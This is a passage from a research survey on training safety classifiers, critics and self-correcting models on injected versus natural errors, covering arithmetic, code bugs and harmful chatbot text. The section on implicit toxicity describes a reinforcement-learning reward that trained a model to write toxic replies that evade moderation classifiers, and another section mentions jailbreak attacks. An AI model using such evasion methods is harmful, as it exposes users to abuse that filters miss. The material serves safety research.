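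Large models can also recognise text inserted into their output, which complicates any test that relies on such text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified 9% to 35% of inserted passages that contradicted its preferences and never mistook its own text for an insertion.

### The same error in two places

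If surprise alone determined whether models correct an error, they should readily correct an absurd one in their own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested something close to this prediction on 14 models with no special training in self-correction. Each error appeared with the same wording in two conditions, once in the user's message and once in the model's own answer, which the model then had to continue.

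The errors came from three sources. The simplest were wrong answers to trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Others were mistakes that GPT-4.1 inserted into school maths solutions. The rest were natural mistakes that a version of GPT-4, rather than the tested models, had made in harder problems.

| Source of the errors | Corrected in the user's message | Corrected in the model's own answer | Own answer, followed by "Wait" |
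|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School maths | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder maths | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in own answer ÷ share corrected in user's message)

For school maths, the averages in the table give 1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.88, or about 80%. The average across all models and sets was 64.5%.

A model can find a statement wrong and still carry on as if it were right because the statement is in its own answer. Tsui attributes this to habit, since models rarely see an answer change course during training. In common collections of training answers, only 5% to 10% of the answers have a sentence that starts with a word such as "wait" or "however". Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Several models often failed simply by writing nothing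 further, because the answer already looked finished.

Something similar may happen with harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open a chatbot's turn into the middle of an answer. A probe could distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones much better using the activations at those tokens than using the activations at the answer's latest word. The model had evidently processed the harm, but ordinary generation did not reveal that information.

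The two experiments point to different obstacles. The first is that models seldom interrupt themselves, and training on injected errors removes this obstacle. After such training, Gemma recognised 83% of the multiplication errors injected into its own solution, and Qwen recognised all of them. The second is that a model's own error looks right to it, which injected errors do not address. Tsui's benchmark cannot measure the second obstacle because the tested model made none of the errors in it, and Tsui acknowledges that injected errors may not match the ones models really make. A high score on the benchmark would therefore not show that a model catches its own mistakes.

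### Reinforcement learning on a model's own mistakes

Yu and colleagues trained rewriters with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the better answers among those it writes itself. The mistakes in these answers therefore occur where the model tends to go wrong, and a correction earns a reward only if it fixes the mistake.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt maths problems, then paired its wrong answers with correct ones. Supervised training on these pairs made the model steadily better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but worse at correcting its own new attempts. On-policy data can become off-policy in this way because training changes the model, so that even its own natural errors are no longer typical of it.

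Before training, asking Gemini to revise its answer lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%, mostly because it replaced correct answers with wrong ones. After supervised training on the pairs, revision raised accuracy by 1.8 points. After reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, revision raised accuracy by about 4.4 points, a 15.6-point improvement over the untrained model's 11.2-point loss. On a programming benchmark, the improvement over the untrained model was 9.1 points.

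Ordinary reinforcement learning was not enough to teach models to correct their own answers. A model can earn the same reward by giving its best answer first and then leaving it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues found that models tended to do this, so they trained in two stages. The first stage improved the model's second attempt while keeping its first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage gave a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

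The models in Tsui's study fit this pattern. Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3-14B corrected 12% of the errors placed in its own answer in its normal mode and 84% in its reasoning mode. But adding "Wait" in the normal mode raised the rate to 88%, so with supplied errors, reinforcement learning may mainly have taught models to stop and check.

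### The same comparison with harm

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the arithmetic experiment with harmful text. The team, which included several people who had worked on BSAFE, first improved BSAFE's training data. The model to be trained wrote good answers to real chat requests, and a program then inserted harmful passages where they fitted the context. The model learned to emit one marker naming the type of harm and another giving the number of tokens to delete, and then to continue with the original text.

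This is injected harm in the strict sense, with a host text that the model can be trained to restore. With the earlier data, a judge model preferred an ordinary model's answers to a BSAFE model's 71.8% of the time. The new data solved this problem, making the two almost level.

Some of the models then went through reinforcement learning on their own answers. Another language model, the critic, checked each answer for harm. An answer received +1 if it was safe throughout or if the model successfully retracted the harm, and −1 if harm remained and the model retracted nothing. The penalty was 0.5 for a needless retraction and 0.2 for a failed one.

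The two main tests both drew on LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations. In one, the testers placed harmful text in the middle of the model's answer. In the other, the models answered harmful requests with no text supplied, so they produced any harmful text themselves (on-policy). The table gives the range of unsafe answers across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models.

| Training | Harm supplied by testers | Models' own answers |
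|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without retraction | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Injected harm | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| Injected harm, then reinforcement learning | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Training on injected harm removed 91% to 96% of the unsafe answers when the testers supplied the harm, but only 39% to 46% when the models wrote their own answers. Reinforcement learning reduced unsafe answers in the second test to almost none, but a developer who ran only the first test would see no benefit from it.

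Most of that improvement seems to come from retraction instead of safer first drafts. In a further test with the models' own answers, 1% were unsafe after the full training. That rose to 18% when the researchers blocked the model's backtrack markers, compared with 24% after instruction tuning alone. The comparison may overstate the role of retraction, because a model that has learned to delete its mistakes may make more of them at first.

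The results are better in the tests with attacks. In one attack, a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. In another, the attacker changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. In both cases, the model still writes the harmful text itself. Yet training on injected harm alone reduced the success rate of these attacks by 84% to 99%, for example from 65.6% to 6.6% on one set of requests. Sel and colleagues included no examples of either attack in the training data.

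So training on injected harm can transfer well to harm that a model writes itself, and it is not clear why it did so much worse on the ordinary LMSYS requests. It may be that the requests in the attack benchmarks are blatantly dangerous, which makes an answer that complies easy to recognise. Real users' requests, and the harm in the answers to them, are more varied.

### What carries over from arithmetic to harm

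The steep falls in the arithmetic experiment probably overstate the problem for blatant harm. A model has to do the sum correctly to notice a wrong carry, but it can notice a slur without knowing what the answer should have said. The earlier comparison with probes showed that models are already good at noticing blatant harm when asked. Current models are also much larger than those in the arithmetic experiment.

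Some harm also arises by chance. A model usually picks its next word at random, with likelier words coming up more often, so it sometimes writes an unlikely sentence. That sentence looks surprising afterwards, as an injected one does. The results on resetting are consistent with this. When Zhang and colleagues switched from always taking the likeliest token to random sampling, unsafe answers rose from 10.8% to 25.2% for the ordinary Gemma, but only from 6.1% to 7.6% for the version that could reset. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, the models' errors were their likeliest continuations.

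The slanted leadership answer is closer to the arithmetic case. If a model tends to advise women to be approachable and let others present the results, such advice won't stand out from the rest of its output. The BSAFE data includes mild examples, such as the sentence that assumes the leader is a man, but Gemma wrote that sentence on request, in an answer that otherwise had no such slant. A model could learn to retract it and still fail to detect a slant present in everything it writes on the subject.

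A model can also repeat a mistake after admitting it, as Qwen sometimes did when it wrote the same wrong number again. A model could likewise withdraw a slanted tip and replace it with another slanted one, because the same tendency produces both. A test that counts retractions would record this as a success, so testers need to read the replacement.

Wu and colleagues briefly tried using language models to write more natural errors, but the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that nobody would make. A developer who asks a language model for a subtle sexist remark may have the same trouble, and will find it harder to notice because no calculation shows what a natural remark would have been.

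Reinforcement learning transfers least easily because a program can check every answer in arithmetic, but a reward for harmless text depends on a critic's judgement. The critic in the 2026 study by Sel and colleagues was right about 98% of the time on 100 examples that the researchers had constructed by hand. A weaker critic, right 82% of the time, still brought unsafe answers down to between 2% and 4%, so occasional errors seem tolerable. But training can reinforce consistent errors. If the critic shares the model's bias about what good advice for a woman looks like, the slanted answer gets the full reward each time and becomes more likely. A separate critic, like those that review another model's code, helps only if its consistent errors differ from the model's.

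## Inserted and real bugs in code

Software is a good place to test whether training on inserted faults transfers to natural ones, because both kinds are available with fairly reliable labels. A program can insert a bug into any working function. Developers can confirm a real bug by finding the later change that fixed it or by running the code, a test that isn't available for harms such as sexism in career advice.

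Two older studies seem to disagree about transfer. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reports that detectors trained on inserted bugs found inserted bugs almost perfectly but did badly on real ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's CriticGPT was also trained mostly on inserted bugs, yet people usually preferred its reviews of naturally faulty code to human reviews. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams tested their models. In more recent tests, current models still miss natural bugs more often than inserted ones, though they miss few of either in short programs.

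### Detectors trained on random bugs

He and colleagues studied three mistakes in Python functions, each involving only one or a few words or symbols:

- *Variable misuse* is using the wrong variable. In one real case, a function that should have checked a horizontal and a vertical shift checked the horizontal one twice.
- A *wrong operator* is, for example, "<" where the code needs "<=".
- *Swapped arguments* are inputs passed to a function in the wrong order.

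Earlier researchers had trained detectors for such mistakes by having a program insert them into working code. The detectors often exceeded 90% accuracy on test sets made the same way. But on real repositories (software projects with their full history of changes), fewer than 10% of their warnings pointed to real bugs, and for one system the figure was 2%.

To find out why, He and colleagues trained a variable-misuse detector on inserted bugs and gave it three tests. The detector was based on CuBERT, a 340-million-parameter relative of BERT pretrained on a large amount of source code. The first test contained 336 clean functions and 336 with inserted bugs, and the detector was nearly perfect. The second replaced the inserted bugs with 336 real ones from GitHub, and recall fell by 56 percentage points and precision by 7. The third kept the real bugs but raised the number of clean functions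 to 61,539, and precision dropped to 3%.

The low recall is therefore due to the nature of real bugs, while the low precision is mostly due to their rarity. In the study's main experiments, the detector trained only on inserted bugs wrongly flagged about 3,350 clean functions. Even if it had caught all 336 real bugs, only 9% of its warnings would have been correct.

The fall in recall is striking because the program that inserted the bugs could also have produced the real ones. He and colleagues used the same rules to insert bugs and to recognise real ones in past code changes. But the program chose among the possible bugs at random, whereas programmers presumably confuse some variables much more often than others. The arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues had the same problem, because it inserted realistic kinds of error in places where real errors don't tend to occur.

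### Inserted bugs first, then real ones

He and colleagues had too few real bugs to train a detector on them alone, so they trained in two phases. The first used about 150,000 working functions for each type of mistake, together with a copy of each function containing an inserted bug. The two versions were so similar that the model sometimes struggled to tell them apart. To help it, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

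contrastive loss = cos(h, h′)

Here *h* and *h′* are the lists of numbers the model uses to represent the clean and buggy versions, and the cosine measures how similar they are. Lowering the loss makes the two lists less similar.

The second phase used 469 to 872 real bugs, depending on the bug type, among 73,000 to 119,000 clean functions. It taught the detector both what real bugs look like and how rare they are. To separate these effects, the researchers also trained a version whose second phase used inserted bugs at the same rarity. All tests used real bugs, at a realistic rarity, from repositories not in the training data. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

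| Training data | Variable misuse | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 3%, 35% | 10%, 49% | 1%, 40% |
| Real bugs only | 0%, 0% | 48%, 26% | 0%, 0% |
| Both, mixed together | 6%, 24% | 13%, 42% | 2%, 33% |
| Inserted bugs, then rare inserted bugs | 36%, 6% | 27%, 6% | 44%, 8% |
| Inserted bugs, then rare real bugs | 65%, 14% | 52%, 44% | 74%, 6% |

Training on rare inserted bugs made the detectors flag bugs much less readily, so precision rose and recall fell sharply. Using real bugs instead roughly doubled both precision and recall for variable misuse. For wrong operators, it doubled precision and raised recall from 6% to 44%. Bugs were equally rare in both versions, so these gains must come from using real bugs.

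The evidence is weaker for swapped arguments. The detector trained on real bugs gave 19 warnings, of which 14 were correct, while the version trained on inserted bugs gave 43, of which 19 were correct. Across all thresholds, two-phase training was not clearly better for this bug type than training on inserted bugs alone, so the second phase may mainly have raised the threshold for giving a warning.

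Inserted bugs were still useful because, without them, the detectors for variable misuse and swapped arguments learned to label all code as clean. A few hundred real examples were enough to correct a detector already trained on inserted bugs, but not to train one from scratch. Mixing all the data worked poorly, probably because the inserted bugs vastly outnumbered the real ones.

He and colleagues then ran the two-phase detectors on more than a thousand other repositories and read 100 warnings of each type. Of the variable-misuse warnings, 50 identified bugs and 10 identified lesser problems such as unused variables. Counting both, precision was about 60%, close to the test result. For swapped arguments, precision was 20%, compared with 74% in the test.

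Only 6 of the warnings about wrong operators were bugs, and 80 concerned poor style, mostly unconventional ways of comparing values that seldom cause a failure. The detector had learned to flag these because programmers had corrected them, so they appeared in the training data as real bugs. The gain in recall for this bug type may therefore come partly from recognising bad style. A developer who collects "natural harm" from moderators' past decisions could have a similar problem, because the classifier would also learn to flag whatever else the moderators tended to remove.

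### CriticGPT and bugs inserted by people

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question and an answer, then writes comments on the faults it finds. OpenAI wanted it to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, since they often miss mistakes in code.

McAleese and colleagues made most of the training data with a method they call tampering. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

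The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings, and CriticGPT was trained by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The researchers tested natural bugs using ChatGPT answers in which an earlier rater had pointed out a clear fault. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons on these bugs, and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The natural bugs were easier for them because a person had already caught each one, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily show a loss in transfer.

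Critics trained without any tampered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 judged this rather than people. McAleese and colleagues suspect the main problem was the rankings. When contractors knew of a specific bug, they could check whether a critique mentioned it, and they agreed more often about which critique was better. Inserted bugs may have helped by making the feedback more reliable, even though they were not realistic. A planted sexist remark could help in the same way, but raters judging critiques of the slanted leadership answer would have no known flaw to check for.

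CriticGPT also showed signs of having adapted to the inserted bugs. After reinforcement learning alone, its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it had learned to omit many types of error that contractors rarely inserted. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. The researchers partly made up for this with a search procedure that forces the model to comment on more passages and keeps the highest-scoring critiques. The 63% result comes from critiques produced with this procedure.

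Some of what CriticGPT learned carried over to other tasks. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person who reviewed the answer with its critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. Second raters without critiques marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as heavily. The comparison favours CriticGPT somewhat, because the 24% covers only answers it had criticised and its critique may have influenced the reviewer. In another experiment, an early version did not significantly help people choose between correct and incorrect solutions to hard programming problems.

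### Checking for traces of tampering

CriticGPT could have learned to notice signs of editing rather than the bugs themselves. To check whether such signs were obvious, McAleese and colleagues trained *discriminators*, classifiers that predict whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Small discriminators performed poorly, and performance improved steadily with size. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught about 54% of the inserted bugs.

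This makes it unlikely that inserting the bugs left a crude trace, but it can't rule out a subtle one. A large discriminator might succeed by finding the bug or by noticing a change in style, and its score doesn't show which. A better check would include code in which the same contractors had made harmless edits, because a discriminator that also flagged that code would be detecting the editing rather than the bugs.

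People can also check bugs for traces of insertion, but they may miss traces that a model would notice. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 experienced Python programmers labelled bugs as real or synthetic and were right only 55% of the time.

Even when inserting a bug leaves no trace, the bug may be unlike those that models make on their own. McAleese and colleagues warn that their inserted bugs are "quite different from the distribution of natural LLM errors". They suggest training models to insert subtle bugs that are closer to natural ones.

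### Why the two studies disagree

Several differences could explain why transfer looked so poor in 2022 and so good in 2024.

| | He and colleagues | McAleese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the training bugs | A program choosing at random | People trying to get past a critic |
| Model | CuBERT, 340 million parameters | GPT-4 family |
| Training signal | Labels for whether code is faulty, where, and the right repair | People's rankings of critiques |
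| Test on natural bugs | Real bugs among far more clean functions | Answers known to be faulty |
| Main result | Precision and recall | Preference over human critics |

The tests alone explain much of the disagreement. Every answer in CriticGPT's natural test contained a known bug, so the test could not measure how many warnings CriticGPT would raise on correct code. Contractors did record invented bugs, and CriticGPT's critiques contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than human critiques did. The 63% preference for CriticGPT's critiques also doesn't measure how many bugs it missed, because it could miss half of them and still be preferred over human critics who missed more.

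However, rarity can't explain the 56-point fall in recall in the earlier study. A likely reason is that CuBERT had to learn what a bug is mostly from the inserted examples. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about bugs, and even ChatGPT without the extra training caught substantially more inserted bugs than the contractors did. The training may mainly have taught CriticGPT to report bugs it could already find.

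He et al. provide some evidence that prior knowledge matters. They applied the same two-phase training to a different kind of network, which had not first learned from a large body of code. For variable misuse, its recall on real bugs was 1%, compared with 14% for CuBERT, though the network's design may also have contributed to the difference.

Choosing the inserted bugs more carefully may also help, but the evidence from the same study is ambiguous. BugLab, an earlier system, trains a second model to choose which bugs to insert. When BugLab's bugs replaced random ones, recall for variable misuse rose from 36% to 51%. But the detector also flagged about 57% more functions, and its precision fell slightly, so the higher recall may only reflect a lower threshold for flagging.

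The form of the feedback could also matter. The ChatGPT code that contractors tampered with probably already contained some natural mistakes. A contractor could reward a critique for finding one of these, but training on fixed labels would penalise a detector for flagging a real bug in code labelled clean.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of the same large model, one on random bugs and the other on the same number of bugs inserted by people, with the same form of feedback. They would then test both on natural bugs hidden among many correct programs. Repeating the experiment with a small model would show how much prior knowledge matters, and repeating it with simple labels would show the effect of the rankings. More recent studies have tested parts of this design.

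### Do current models still find inserted bugs easier?

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) provides the closest comparison. It tested how well 12 models could review hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The natural bugs in the main comparison were failed attempts by code-writing models, confirmed by simulation. The inserted bugs were changes to a single operator or value. On the same 42 designs, the models missed natural bugs in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and inserted bugs in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Ten of the 12 models missed more natural bugs than inserted ones.

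So a test with inserted bugs would have understated the miss rate by a factor of three. But the gap is only about four percentage points, far smaller than for the 2022 detectors. All the models reviewed the same designs, so a few hard ones may account for much of the gap. The study didn't train any models, so it shows that the inserted bugs were easier to find, not that training on them transfers badly.

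False alarms were a bigger problem than missed bugs. On the full set of 114 designs, the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct versions, while all but one model missed at most 3.5% of the buggy versions. Using inserted bugs does not affect the false alarm rate, because the correct versions are the same whichever bugs the test uses.

Results from separate tests differ much more. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six current models accepted only about 1% of short Python and Java programs with planted defects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on real bugs in proposed changes to software projects. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects within its first five comments. The code in this second test was also longer, and finding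 some of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the bugs being real.

Yang and colleagues also show that results depend on how researchers find natural bugs. The best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had noticed before accepting a change, but only 64.2% of those discovered later. The natural bugs in the CriticGPT test were of the first kind. A test of natural harm that includes only answers users or moderators reported could similarly make a classifier look better than it is.

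Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use. OpenAI's later code reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. They found that these abilities helped a GPT-5 reviewer catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. They accepted somewhat lower recall to keep false alarms down, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. They don't say whether the new reviewer was trained on inserted bugs.

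When models search a whole repository without being pointed to a change, they tend to find different bugs from the ones people fix. In *PROBE* (2026), ten models found at most 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. A panel of language models judged most of their other findings to be real bugs too, but these were more often local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons. Random insertion produces much the same kinds of fault, so a test based on it could fail to show that models miss many of the bugs people fix.

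### When the clean code is not clean

Inserting a bug into a program gives a developer a faulty version and a correct one only if the original was correct. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tests models on code with inserted security flaws. It assumes that the original code has none and acknowledges that a model is marked wrong if it finds a flaw that was already there. Farrag found defects in 79 supposedly correct programs that had already passed an audit of their labels. Labels for real bugs can be wrong too. Mahmud found that six "buggy" designs failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed, and Mahmud removed them from the main results.

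The same problem could be worse for injected harm. Suppose a developer uses the slanted leadership answer as a host text and adds a crude remark about women. The original goes into the training set as a harmless example, so the classifier learns to accept the slant. The developer also has no test to catch the slant, as they would for faulty code.

### Bugs made by accident

A developer can also get a model to make mistakes without asking for them. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 add features to existing software. Whenever a feature broke one of the project's tests, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they also told the same model to insert bugs.

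The deliberate bugs were less varied than the real ones, and many involved data that different parts of a program share and change by mistake. This may be partly because the instructions suggested several bugs of this kind. A developer who gives a model examples of sexist remarks to insert could narrow the training data in the same way.

Sonwane and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters on successful repairs of either deliberate or accidental bugs and tested it on 500 real problems from GitHub. The model had already been trained on other bugs and solved 49.9% of the problems before this extra training. Training on deliberate bugs left that score unchanged, while the same amount of training on accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%. But a model with 14 billion parameters fell from 41.1% to 40.4% after the same kind of training on accidental bugs.

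These small differences are weak evidence that accidental bugs make better training data. The accidental bugs were also harder and involved changes to about three times as many files, so their advantage may not come from being unintentional. And the models learned to repair bugs they had been told about, which is easier than noticing them.

Choosing inserted bugs carefully may be an alternative. *RXSynth* (2026) cites earlier work in which synthetic bugs selected for their similarity to real ones made better training data than a larger, unfiltered set. But training on real bugs doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) tested detectors on a new collection of security flaws after training them on existing ones. Scores fell from 0.776 to 0.519 for detectors trained on BigVul, and from 0.713 to 0.607 for those trained on CVEfixes. Both training collections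 come from real projects, so when a detector trained on inserted bugs scores lower in a transfer test, part of the drop may come from the change of dataset rather than from the use of inserted bugs.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) combines deliberate and accidental bugs. A model inserts bugs and then tries to fix them, and its failed repairs become new bugs to train on. The failed repairs are closer to natural mistakes because the model was trying to write correct code. Unlike randomly inserted bugs, they also occur where the model tends to go wrong.

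A developer of safety models could borrow this idea by asking a model to repair answers with injected harm and keeping the repairs that are still harmful. An attempt to remove a sexist remark might leave advice that is polite but still slanted, which is closer to the harm that injection usually misses. Software tests find failed repairs automatically, but a person or another model would have to recognise the remaining slant.

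## Implicit, contextual and fully generated harm

Harm in a chatbot's answer may lie in what a polite sentence implies, in who receives the advice, or in the purpose of the whole text, rather than in a particular passage. Injected data represents these cases worst, because injection adds a harmful passage to an otherwise harmless answer. Bugs in code differ from such harm because they usually sit in particular lines, and running the program can reveal them.

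### Answers with nothing to cut out

Suppose a chatbot tells a manager, "You may be surprised how well your older colleagues cope with the new software." This is a mild case of implicit harm, because no word in it is offensive but it insults older people by assuming they struggle with software. A classifier trained on inserted insults would probably miss it. A classifier that had learned to flag any mention of older people would also flag harmless sentences. A rewriter trained to remove harmful spans would either copy the sentence or delete it, but a better repair would be to recommend the same training for everyone.

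A recipe for peanut noodles can be an example of contextual harm. It is fine for most people but dangerous for a user who mentioned a peanut allergy three messages earlier. A span-trained classifier would pass it, since every sentence in it would count as harmless in the training data. The recipe is easy to fix given the earlier message, but training a rewriter on pairs of harmful and clean texts never requires it to use earlier messages.

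Fully generated harm extends through the whole output, as in a glowing review of a restaurant that the reviewer has never visited. Every sentence in it, such as "The soup was hot and the staff were friendly", could appear in an honest review. The classifier therefore has no odd sentence to find, and if the rewriter deletes some of the sentences, the rest is still a fake review.

### Harm diluted in long texts

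Even openly harmful sentences are harder to find among many harmless ones. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested whether three language models could identify the harmful sentences in numbered lists. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special training for the task. The sentences were mostly tweets and Wikipedia comments from existing collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The lists ranged from 600 to 6,000 tokens, or roughly 20 to 200 sentences, and harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of each list.

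Recall fell as the lists grew longer. When the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, both recall and precision fell. F1 averaged over the harmful and harmless classes was highest when about a quarter of the text was harmful. When half was harmful, the models found more of the harm but also flagged more harmless sentences. Harm near the start was usually easier to find than harm near the end.

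The models estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well even when they picked the wrong ones. That might be good enough for a classifier that assigns one label to a whole answer, but a rewriter that relied on such a model to locate the harm would edit the wrong sentences.

The models found explicit harm more easily than implicit harm, both in the lists and when judging one sentence at a time. The table shows recall for single sentences.

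| Model | Hate speech, explicit | Hate speech, implicit | Offensive, explicit | Offensive, implicit | Toxic, explicit | Toxic, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 88% | 94% | 81% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 69% | 87% | 59% | 98% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 89% | 90% | 72% | 99% | 95% |

Llama had high recall, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 60% of the harmless sentences in the hate-speech collection, compared with about 31% for Qwen.

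People wrote the harmful sentences, so the harm was natural, but the researchers joined unrelated sentences at random, so the test texts were still spliced. Unlike in ordinary injection, a harmful sentence does not stand out as off-topic, because none of the sentences belong together. Ghorbanpour and Fraser note that the lack of coherence may make the task easier, since the models never have to follow harm through a connected text. The results are good evidence about dilution but provide little evidence about an answer that is slanted throughout.

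They also suggest that injected harm may be harder to detect in one respect. A lone inserted sentence takes up a much smaller share of an answer than the natural harm did in the answers that Li and colleagues collected. A classifier that can find such a sentence should not have trouble finding the harm in those answers merely because it takes up too little of the text.

### Implicit toxicity written by language models

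Language models can write implicit harm that classifiers miss. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for toxic replies that relied on devices such as sarcasm and euphemism instead of openly toxic words. In one example, a user calls it awesome that children helped out in factories during the Industrial Revolution, and the model replies that they learned valuable skills. Three people judged each reply, and about 57% of the replies counted as toxic.

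Five classifiers missed between 58% and 97% of those toxic replies. Two commercial services, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool, did worst, each missing 97%. Both were already weak on older collections. Perspective missed 72% of the toxic statements in ToxiGen, an earlier set of implicit hate speech that GPT-3 wrote. A classifier built on a GPT-3 model missed only 9% of the toxic statements in ToxiGen but 58% of the new replies, so the new replies were harder even for a classifier that could handle other implicit harm.

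The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make a 13-billion-parameter Llama model better at evading detection. The main part of its reward was

reward = preference for implicit toxicity − α × probability that a classifier calls the reply toxic

where α sets the weight of evading the classifier. The preference score came from a separate model and was needed because a reply can also avoid detection by being harmless. Without it, the share of toxic replies fell from 59% to 21%. With the full reward, the classifier used in training missed 90% of the toxic replies, up from 64% before reinforcement learning. The other four also missed more, although the Llama model had not trained against them.

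Training on labelled examples of this harm largely solved the problem within the experiment. Wen and colleagues trained a small RoBERTa classifier on 4,000 toxic replies from the two models, together with an older set of conversations. It found 82% of GPT-3.5's toxic replies and 79% of the Llama model's. A version trained without the Llama examples found 72% of the Llama model's toxic replies, compared with 10% for a classifier trained only on the older conversations. So the training transferred from one model's implicit toxicity to another's, even though the second model had learned to evade detection. But the researchers deliberately had both models write toxic replies. The results also give only recall, so the new classifier may raise more false alarms.

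A more recent study, *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026), found similar weaknesses with more varied text. Language models wrote harmful comments in real Reddit threads, each playing a character with an invented biography, interests and a way of causing trouble. In a thread about why Korean pop stars have similar usernames, one character compared the usernames to the stars' plastic surgery. The table gives the share of harmful comments that each classifier detected. One set of characters followed categories of abuse from an existing benchmark, and the other followed trolling strategies.

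| Classifier | Existing abuse benchmark | New abusive comments | Two existing trolling benchmarks | New trolling comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 50% | 21% | 15–22% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 44% | 1% | 12–14% | 10% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68% | 37% | 26–31% | 18% |
| Perspective API | 90% | 66% | 44–49% | 20% |
| Average | 63% | 31% | 24–29% | 14% |

These rates are low even though Lee and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a detection, instead of the usual 0.5. Five people checked 100 sampled comments, half of them written to be harmless, and their majority verdict matched the intended label 96% of the time. The harmless comments came from characters told to be helpful, which probably made them easy to tell apart from the harmful ones.

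Some of the misses may occur because the classifiers' safety policies don't forbid trolling. That would explain why scores are also low on the older trolling benchmarks. It does not explain the drop for abuse, because the new comments followed the same categories as the existing benchmark.

The characters also made the text less repetitive. Llama 3.1 70B's trolling comments used 6,776 different words with the characters and 4,044 without them. A developer could use the same method to vary injected remarks, which tend to repeat a few insults, but the remarks would still be separate from the advice around them.

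### Labelling an answer that is harmful throughout

Li and colleagues tried to mark the harm inside whole answers. Their dataset, FineHarm, has a label for every token, but nobody had inserted the harm, so there was no record of where it was. They first had GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make an answer harmless, and treated the deleted words as the harmful ones. In the example they gave the model to imitate, "Igniting fires" is deleted from "Igniting fires in vehicles, such as cars, trucks, or boats", which leaves a harmless but meaningless phrase. They also tried marking the words to which a model without safety training gave a much higher probability than a safety-trained one did. They checked the results by hand and found neither method reliable.

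They settled on a simpler rule. A language model first labels each sentence as harmful or harmless. Every content word in a harmful sentence, such as a noun, verb or adjective, then counts as harmful, while words such as "of" and "and" do not. This marks 32.8% of the words in harmful answers to harmful prompts as harmful. The word labels are less precise than they look, because the model judges only whole sentences.

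The rule also needs a harmful sentence to start from. Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer only if the language model found at least one harmful sentence in it. The number of harmful answers fell from 14,064 to 12,837 during this process, so the filter may have removed about 9% of them. Some of the removed answers were probably mislabelled. Others may have been harmful only as a whole, like the fake review, and injected data also lacks answers of this kind.

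Li and colleagues trained a *streaming monitor* on these labels, a classifier that can stop an answer while the language model is still writing it. During training it has two outputs. One scores each token using only the prompt and the text so far, and the other judges the complete answer. The training loss combines three parts:

loss = α × token loss + (1 − α) × whole-answer loss + β × consistency loss

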